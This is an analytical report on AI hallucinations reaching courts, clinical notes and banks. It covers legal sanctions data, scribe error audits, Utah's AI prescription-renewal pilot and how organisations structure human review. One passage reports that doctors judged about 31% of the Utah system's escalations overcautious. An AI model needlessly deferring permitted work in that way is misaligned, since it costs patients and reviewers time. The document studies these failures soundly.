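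Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he punished them for the cover-up as well as the original mistake. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was. It contained 712 decisions from around the world at the end of that year (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

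Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He leaves out fake citations that no court wrote about. He includes decisions that ended in a warning, so not all 2,334 entries are sanctions.

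He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. American decisions made up 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in October 2026, which may reflect easier access to records more than the habits of American lawyers.

### Who gets caught, and with which tools

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and analysed the American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by the download date.

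*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British collection, has a similar split. The barrister Matthew Lee classifies 64 of its 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer, 18 as involving lawyers or law-firm teams, and the rest as mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures do not establish which group makes more errors. Nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI. Judges may also check some groups more closely than others, and Lee quotes a call for "extreme caution" when a person without a lawyer cites earlier cases.

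Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind such filings in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn suggests that heavy caseloads and a lack of support make AI tools attractive to lawyers in small practices. That is plausible, but small practices also handle a large share of ordinary litigation, so they would appear often even if they were as careful as larger firms.

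Courts usually do not establish which tool caused the error. In 466 of the 587 lawyer entries, the database gives the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". By Vaquill's count, 117 entries name at least one product:

| Tool | Lawyer entries naming it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
| Products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis | about 30–40 |
| Claude | 14 |
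| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

Vertical tools therefore appear in a quarter to a third of the entries that name a product. We can't tell from this share whether they are more or less risky than ChatGPT, because no one has counted the filings that lawyers prepare with each. A named tool also may not have caused the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, and the court did not determine where the errors had come from. The entries do show that errors still reach judges when lawyers use products built for legal research.

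### What courts do about it

Fines are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. The highest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. These figures include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The database also records a professional sanction in 116 entries. At least 313 entries, more than half, have neither a dollar figure nor a professional sanction.

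Judges often base the penalty on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the problem. The appeals court in *Fletcher* imposed $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also wrote that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it.

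Some lawyers make things worse with a superficial correction. In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a cover-up. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

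### Why the database gives no error rate

Charlotin told Robert that he does not consider hallucinations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." This opinion goes against his commercial interest, since he has developed an automated checker for legal references. American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year, and his entries are a tiny fraction of them. But a lawyer deciding whether to trust a tool needs to know how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, and nobody counts how many filings are AI-assisted.

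An error enters the database only if the lawyer misses it, someone else notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. In symbols,

entries = F × r × c,

where F is the number of AI-assisted filings, r is the share that contain a residual error, and c is the share of those faulty filings that end up in the database. Only the left side is known. For American lawyers in 2026, it was 361 by mid-October. If half of the faulty filings end up in the database, there were about 720 of them. If only 2% do, there were about 18,000. Supposing that lawyers made a million AI-assisted filings in that time, the error rate would be 0.07% in the first case and 1.8% in the second, and the database cannot show which is closer.

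The share c also depends on the type of error. An invented case is easy to expose and embarrassing enough for a judge to mention, but a judge may treat a misreading of a real case as ordinary bad advocacy. The database therefore probably overrepresents fabricated sources relative to misgrounded statements.

The number of cases seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. This is plausible, since current models can search for a case before citing it.

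However, recent totals are incomplete, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 entries for earlier years. The database had 712 entries at the end of December 2025, so he seems to have added about 230 older decisions since then. Another 86 decisions would bring the third quarter up to the first quarter's current total. Court decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they discuss, so even a real decline would partly reflect how lawyers worked earlier.

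Errors may also be getting harder to notice. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If filings shift from citing nonexistent cases to misdescribing real ones, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the number of errors stays the same.

Some inventions concern the evidence in a case rather than legal sources. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Searching a database of cases would not expose that error, so someone has to compare the brief with the trial record.

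### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes in unusual detail how errors from a specialized AI tool reached a court. The Sixth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug case, and the trial judge applied a provision that increases the recommended sentence for people who lead or supervise others. Farris appealed that decision. His lawyer, Steven Howe, was paid with public funds because Farris could not afford a lawyer.

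Howe's office acquired Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel in August 2025. A staff member uploaded documents from the trial court, and CoCounsel produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file. He prepared the reply brief the same way. He told the court that he had never used CoCounsel for an appeal and was unfamiliar with it. He had not faced discipline in 40 years of practice.

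The judges first became suspicious because the file containing the main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then checked its contents and found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited:

| Source cited | What Howe's brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the sentencing guidelines | A quotation that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant in a crime | The commentary does not contain those words |
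| *United States v. Washington* | A quotation that helping with a crime is not enough without authority to make decisions, from a case in which the court reversed the increase | The opinion does not contain those words, and the court upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | A quotation that there was no evidence the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, given as the reason the court threw out the increase | The opinion does not contain those words. The court threw out the increase over a counting rule that was irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor |

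The judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority, so they ruled out a mix-up of citations. On 23 February 2026 they ordered Howe to supply a copy of everything he had cited and to explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly verified the draft.

On 3 April the court denied Howe pay for his work on the appeal. It referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. It also removed him from the case, locked his briefs and ordered the appointment of a new lawyer to write new ones. Farris had done nothing wrong in the appeal, but he had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

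Howe's briefs cited only real authorities, but the judges held that this did not excuse him. They also faulted him for leaving a staff member to supervise the AI work and warned that the risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

An automatic check that each source exists would have passed all three citations. Searching the sources for the quoted words would have shown within minutes that none of the three quotations appeared in them. Someone had to read at least the outcome of *Washington* to discover that the court had upheld the increase. Howe spent six hours on the draft but either skipped both steps or did not do them carefully enough, which shows that time spent improving a draft is a poor measure of how thoroughly it has been checked.

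The opinion does not record whether anyone used CoCounsel's function for comparing each assertion with its source. The case therefore shows that a lawyer could produce and file a brief without benefiting from that safeguard, but not how well the safeguard works. It also does not provide an error rate for CoCounsel, because error-free briefs drafted with it would never have led to an opinion like this one.

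### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

Two weeks after *Farris*, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, admitted a similar failure. The firm had filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, cohead of its restructuring group, wrote to the judge to apologise for errors that included AI hallucinations (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026).

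Sullivan & Cromwell's motion in a Chapter 15 bankruptcy case contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion also misquoted the federal Bankruptcy Code. Any bankruptcy lawyer could have quickly checked the code, which is public. The firm's list of corrections was three pages long, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

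Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm told the court it had comprehensive AI policies and training requirements. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm also admitted its standard review had missed the errors. After learning of them, the firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it believed came from AI.

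The case weakens the idea that hallucinations are mainly a problem for small practices without support. A large firm can have several layers of review, but the reviewers at each layer may rely on the others to check the citations, and in an emergency they all have little time. The motion also asked the judge to grant some relief without first hearing the other side. In that situation, the opponent who would normally catch an error may not see the motion until the judge has acted on it.

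### Scribe notes at UC Davis

Medicine has no public database of faulty AI notes comparable to Charlotin's. Patients' charts are private, and the FDA's public reports of device problems seldom cover ambient scribes. The best evidence comes from hospitals that have examined their own notes.

UC Davis Health, a university hospital system in California, tested an ambient scribe in July and August 2024. Taylor (2026) reports in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 31 volunteer doctors used it for 7,545 notes. The hospital asked each doctor to rate up to 20 drafts, and they rated 356 in total. They looked for four kinds of fault and scored each from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

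| Fault in the draft | Notes affected | Notes with a fault scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

The serious faults included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the doctor's plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. One draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but doctors rated 22% of the hallucinations as serious, compared with 11% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern in mock consultations, though the UC Davis numbers are small.

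The hospital counted something as a hallucination only if nobody had discussed it during the visit. Under a broader definition, many of the wrongly attributed remarks would count too. If the note lists a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, it is false even though someone mentioned the drug.

If the rated notes were representative, about 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts, or roughly 400, contained a seriously risky fault. With a catch rate of 95%, the formula for residual errors gives

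7,545 × 0.053 × (1 − 0.95) ≈ 20.

About 20 risky notes from 31 doctors would then have entered patients' charts in two months. At a catch rate of 80%, about 80 would have. Because the sample is small, the true number of risky drafts could plausibly be anywhere from 260 to 620, even if the ratings were unbiased.

The study did not measure the catch rate. Its closest evidence was the vendor's figure for the share of words doctors changed before signing, available for 960 notes. The median was 9%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. If those notes had contained serious faults as often as the others, about 60 of the 400 risky drafts would have gone into the charts unchanged, and the catch rate could not have exceeded 85%.

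That calculation is probably too pessimistic. The doctors found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, so a doctor could have read all the unedited notes carefully and correctly left them alone. But a doctor who signed without reading would also have left them unedited. The hospital could have told these cases apart by checking a sample of unedited notes against recordings of the visits.

Heavy editing is also weak evidence that doctors are catching errors. The ear, nose and throat doctors reported no faults in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet in the notes with editing data they changed a median of 34% of the words, probably to adjust the style or format. A doctor who deletes one wrong drug name changes almost none of the text but may prevent a serious injury.

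Taylor acknowledges other weaknesses in the ratings. The doctors were early adopters, who may have liked the tool more than their colleagues would or used it more skilfully. Most rated fewer drafts than the hospital asked for, and those who rated more may have differed from the rest.

They also rated notes of their own visits, usually several hours later and without comparing them with a recording. A doctor who has forgotten what a patient said about a drug will not notice the scribe's mistake, either when signing the note or when rating it, so the true error rate may be higher than the reported one. However, the doctors knew their patients and what they had meant to write, which an outside rater would not. The software is more than two years old, so the figures may not apply to current products.

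### Ontario's twenty approved scribes

In Canada, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026, contains alarming figures about AI scribes, but they come from tests during procurement, not from real visits. They don't show that scribes were putting the wrong drugs into most patients' records, although reports of the audit might give that impression.

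Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved scribes for doctors and other health professionals. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. The auditor reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval. Every one of them had produced at least one inaccuracy:

| Problem | Approved systems (of 20) |
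|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 |

The invented details included a blood test that nobody had mentioned and a statement that the doctor had found no masses. A later doctor might take that statement as the result of an examination and see no need to repeat the examination.

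The 60% figure for wrong drugs is the share of systems that made such an error, not the share of notes that contained one. All the vendors used the same two recordings, so one unclear drug name could have caused most of the errors. Two recordings are enough to show that a system can make a dangerous mistake, but too few to show how often it would do so across thousands of visits.

The tests could also have made the systems look better than they were. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and promised not to edit them. Because there was no live demonstration, a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The auditor noted this risk but did not accuse any vendor of doing it.

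Poor results had little effect on who won approval. The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 available points, about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159. Vendors needed 371 points but had no minimum score for accuracy, so a scribe could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. The approved systems averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Under guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding a confirmation step. This would record who had accepted each note, though a hurried doctor could confirm a note without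 reading it.

Supply Ontario agreed to explore mandatory confirmation with vendors and to set minimum scores in future purchases. It rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that its balance of requirements was appropriate. The government said it has already acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026).

The audit describes one incident from real use, a privacy breach rather than a hallucination. In September 2024 an unapproved transcription tool recorded a hospital meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. The auditor did not examine signed notes from patients' visits, so the audit cannot show how many of the AI scribes' mistakes doctors caught.

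### Why banks leave so little trace

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for exaggerating their use of AI in their marketing. These are the best-known early AI enforcement cases in American finance, but they concerned false claims made by people at the firms, not anything a language model had invented.

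Customers have complained about bank chatbots for years. In a 2023 report, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer protection law, described people who could not get useful answers from them. The bureau warned that banks could break the law if a chatbot gave customers wrong information. But many of those chatbots followed fixed rules or chose from prepared answers, so complaints about them are poor evidence about hallucinations. The bureau also publishes individual complaints, sorted by product and type of problem, but a customer who receives a wrong figure for a fee may not know whether a person or a language model wrote the message.

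Bank supervision is mostly confidential. If examiners find invented covenants in a bank's credit memos, they normally describe the problem in an examination report, which federal rules generally forbid the bank to publish. Agencies publish most formal enforcement orders, but they often get banks to fix problems without issuing one. The bank could therefore correct its memos and change its procedures without any outsider learning of the problem.

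A false statement in a bank's files can also go unnoticed for years. Suppose an AI-drafted memo includes a false requirement that a borrower keep its earnings at 1.2 times its debt payments. As long as the borrower pays on time, nobody has much reason to compare the memo with the loan agreement. If the borrower later defaults, the bank may blame the economy or the analyst's judgment and never trace the mistake to the software.

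Errors that reach customers are more visible, but a bank can often settle the complaint with a refund and an apology. Many consumer contracts send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Brokerage customers usually go to arbitration run by FINRA, which publishes the awards but often without detailed reasons, so a reader may learn that a firm paid compensation but not that a chatbot had misquoted a rule.

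The shortage of public incidents is therefore weak evidence that banks' tools are accurate. Few incidents would become public if the tools made very few errors, but also if banks found most of the errors and corrected them privately. Charlotin's database would not show which explanation is right, because it includes a bank's dispute only when someone puts hallucinated material before a court. Even then, the entry would usually record a mistake by the bank's lawyers or its opponent, not by an analyst preparing a loan.

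## How organisations divide work between the tool and the reviewer

Organisations seldom hear about the errors their reviewers miss, so they have to decide in advance how much a person will check and how they will notice if the checking becomes less careful. More automation saves professionals more time but leaves fewer chances to catch a false statement. There are four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | Who checks what, and when | Evidence that checking has weakened |
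|---|---|---|---|
| The tool drafts | A scribe's note or the first draft of a brief | The professional edits and signs the whole text before anyone uses it | Reviewers miss planted errors, or sign faster than they could have read |
| The tool recommends | An answer to a financial adviser's question | The professional decides, and may open the source first | People follow wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones |
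| The tool acts after approval | A prescription renewal that waits for a doctor | An approver accepts or rejects each action before it takes effect | A second approver finds problems that the first let through |
| The tool acts alone, with later sampling | A renewal that goes straight to the pharmacy | A reviewer reads a sample afterwards | Complaints reveal kinds of error that the sample never found |

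An organisation has to seek out this evidence because its routine figures are ambiguous. If a doctor approves 99% of a tool's proposals, the tool may be excellent or the doctor may have stopped reading them. Similarly, the unedited notes at UC Davis could have been perfect or unread.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first but could end up checking only a small sample. Utah's AI office can set state rules aside while a company tests a product under supervision. The terms for Doctronic, signed in October 2025, are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

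A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions, for a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It asks the patient about their condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. Finally, it either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor licensed in Utah. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It must hand over any case with conflicting information, unusual complexity or signs of a drug-related problem. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

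A prescription renewal implies that the drug is still right for the patient. That claim can be unsupported, just as a line in a clinical note can, even if every sentence in the renewal is true.

The original list had 192 medicines, including statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. It left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). But after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the memo proposed requiring recent test results for some blood thinners and a diuretic, so the original list was less cautious than those exclusions suggest. The memo also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The state has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate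 for headaches, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The software can see which prescriptions the patient has filled, but not necessarily the patient's chart, which might show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office admits in its memo that such information matters most for chronic diseases, which the pilot covers. It still decided not to require access to the chart, because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and could lose access to the service. It proposed that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and record the reason if they refuse. The office argues that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny either, which is probably true, but that is a low standard for a new system to meet.

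The patient's own doctor may not catch a mistake, because Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber to a renewal. Its chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell the prescriber, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where other doctors can look it up.

### From full review to a sample

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

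As with the lawyer's sample of contract summaries, even a perfect result would not establish a very low error rate. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.2%. Finding none among the next 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3%. The agreement also lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks.

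With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients is little more than one per drug, so the system could have finished the first phase after renewing hardly any blood thinners. The state later fixed this by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 filled prescriptions before that group can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

Sampling in the third phase has a different purpose from the earlier reviews. Over several months it can show that the system has become worse, but it will miss most bad renewals. If the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are seriously wrong, a 5% sample will contain an average of 0.5 of the ten bad renewals, and in about 60% of months it will contain none (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). On average, the review can't catch more than 5% of bad renewals, however carefully the doctor reads. Most patients who receive one will have to rely on the pharmacist to notice.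 Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

Utah has been stricter with newer pilots in which AI chooses a treatment, such as a cream for mild acne. At first, two doctors must independently approve each prescription. To move past this stage, the software's choices must match the doctors' at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and it must never miss a condition that should have stopped it. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under human review.

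A second independent reviewer also lets an organisation estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. For example, suppose one doctor flags 20 bad prescriptions and another flags 16, with 12 flagged by both. The second doctor caught 12 of the first doctor's 20, or 60%. If the second doctor also caught 60% of the errors the first one missed, there are 16 / 0.6, or about 27, errors in total. The doctors found 24 between them, so both missed about three. The true number is probably higher, because both doctors may well miss the same plausible errors.

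### The first results

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. An outside team had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Results for the first five months followed in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

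| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought that appropriate | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 87 |

Without the review, those 65 renewals would have gone to a pharmacy before anyone asked for the missing information, which in some cases was a laboratory result. A second doctor looked at these cases and judged most of the renewals acceptable. Counting a recommendation as sound if either doctor approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. However, the second doctor seems to have seen only the cases in which the first had objected, so this step could only raise the figure. The choice of counting method determines whether the result would meet the 95% threshold that Utah set for the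 newer pilots.

Utah told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, according to the state's slides, *Healthcare AI*. That comparison is more useful than the percentage of cases in which reviewers agreed with the software. But the American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone don't show a tool is safe to use independently. The reviewers judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so if the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor could agree with it and both could be wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation.

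Doctors thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious, which is a drawback of letting the tool abstain. The office called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. The published agreement rates would then describe an older version, and the newly approved borderline cases would be the most likely to contain mistakes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned that vendors can significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the original level of scrutiny.

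Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That is probably not entirely true, since every escalation takes up a doctor's time. Another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, leaves less to the company's discretion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its software must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

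The agreement protects Doctronic from some state enforcement but does not affect patients' right to sue. The company's terms of service, however, stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against AI errors or set aside their own funds.

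Each renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name, but the doctor may not have seen it. The agreement specifically shields a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI.

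Doctors objected to the pilot early on. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the agreement and complaining that the board had learned of it only afterwards. Officials refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This was a good defence of the first phase but hardly applies to the third. Board members have since joined a working group that reviews new proposals.

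The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July human doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's original term ended in October, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah approved three more health pilots that month, and that these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

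### Google's alternative: take the history, withhold the advice

Google researchers have tested a design in which a doctor's approval is a permanent requirement. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews a patient but may not give individual medical advice. It writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft plan, which a supervising doctor can edit before the patient hears the diagnosis or plan. The doctor does not have to be present for the interview.

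The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients to compare g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who were also barred from giving advice. The chatbot took better histories and proposed better plans, and the final decisions after supervision were also better. Supervising it took less time than a full consultation had in earlier research. The researchers acknowledge that the test probably understated the clinicians' abilities, because clinicians are normally allowed to advise the patients they interview.

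Google's design shares one of Utah's weaknesses, because the supervising doctor also relies on a history that the software took. However, a wrong diagnosis stays in a draft until someone with the authority to change it has looked at it. The design saves less labour, since the doctor's workload grows with every patient. Utah's third phase is attractive because it would remove most of that work, but this is also its main risk.

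### Morgan Stanley's assistant for advisers

In September 2023, Morgan Stanley, an American bank and brokerage, launched an AI assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4 for its financial advisers rather than its clients. The assistant answers advisers' questions using about 100,000 of the bank's research reports and internal documents. The adviser reads the answer, decides whether it suits the client and remains responsible for what they tell the client.

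Limiting the documents a tool can use does not keep out old or conflicting advice. A research collection may contain last year's recommendation to buy a share and this year's recommendation to sell it. An answer based on the older one would contradict the current advice, even if it cited its source accurately.

According to OpenAI's published account of the project, advisers and prompt engineers graded the assistant's summaries for accuracy and coherence before release, and the team used the grades to improve the assistant's instructions. The bank also reran a set of sample questions every day to find weaknesses. These daily tests would show that a software update had made the answers worse, but not that advisers had stopped opening the sources. The bank could check for that by comparing a sample of advisers' emails with the documents behind them, as part of the review of correspondence that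 brokerage rules already require.

According to OpenAI, more than 98% of adviser teams were using the assistant by 2024. That year the bank added Debrief, which takes notes at client meetings with the client's consent and drafts a follow-up email for the adviser to edit. The bank's tools now draft as well as recommend, but their output still goes through an adviser before it reaches the client. Neither company appears to have published an error rate for either product. Heavy use doesn't show that the tools are accurate, because people also make heavy use of tools they trust too much.

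### A citation check that failed

From July 2025, the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger required an experienced lawyer to review AI drafts for accuracy and completeness. A brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a dispute over legal fees, still reached the court with invented quotations. As mentioned earlier, the chair of a firm's AI subcommittee responded by removing the quotation marks.

According to Brinsa, the chair, Richard Rollo, was running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to draft and shorten arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without reading the authorities or rechecking the citations himself. The policy assigned the review to an experienced lawyer, but Rollo, the most experienced person involved, relied on the junior lawyer and the paralegal.

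The judge penalised Rollo but not the firm, treating its policy and training as exceptional circumstances. She did not order more training for him because he had already completed several AI courses and taught others. Her reasoning was fair to the firm, but it means that a policy can protect a firm from punishment even when it fails to prevent the error. This gives other firms more reason to write a policy than to check whether anyone follows it.

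A safer procedure would start the check only after the text is final, because a model that shortens a paragraph can turn a paraphrase into a false quotation. Software would search each source for the quoted words. A lawyer would then open each case, note the page and the holding that support the sentence, and repeat this for any sentence that someone later changes. The person who signs the brief would then redo a few randomly chosen checks. At ten minutes per authority, a brief with 30 authorities would take five hours to check, not counting the signer's checks.

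The firm learned of the failure from the opposing side. A record of what each check found would give earlier warning. If a checker reviews 40 AI-assisted briefs and never corrects a citation, a partner should find out why.

### What these cases leave out

None of these organisations is typical. Utah published its documents because it runs a public programme that became controversial. The account of Morgan Stanley's tests comes from the company that sold it the model, and Google's researchers evaluated their own system. The Delaware procedure is public only because it failed. Reports of success tend to come from sellers and reports of failure from courts, so counting either kind would not show how often an arrangement works.

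The three real deployments also lack a comparison group. Doctronic's doctors wanted more information for 9% of the renewals that the software recommended, but they didn't review human doctors' renewals in the same way, so we don't know whether 9% is unusually high or low. Utah could find out by having doctors review a mix of human and AI renewals without knowing which was which. Similarly, nobody knows how many false quotations the Delaware firm's procedure had stopped before *Leiske*.

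### Does checking use up the time saved?

Suppose a document takes 60 minutes to write by hand. If an AI tool cuts drafting to 10 minutes but a full check takes 40, the professional saves 10 minutes. If the check took 50 minutes, the tool would save no time, which is what Yuvaraj's paradox predicts for much legal work.

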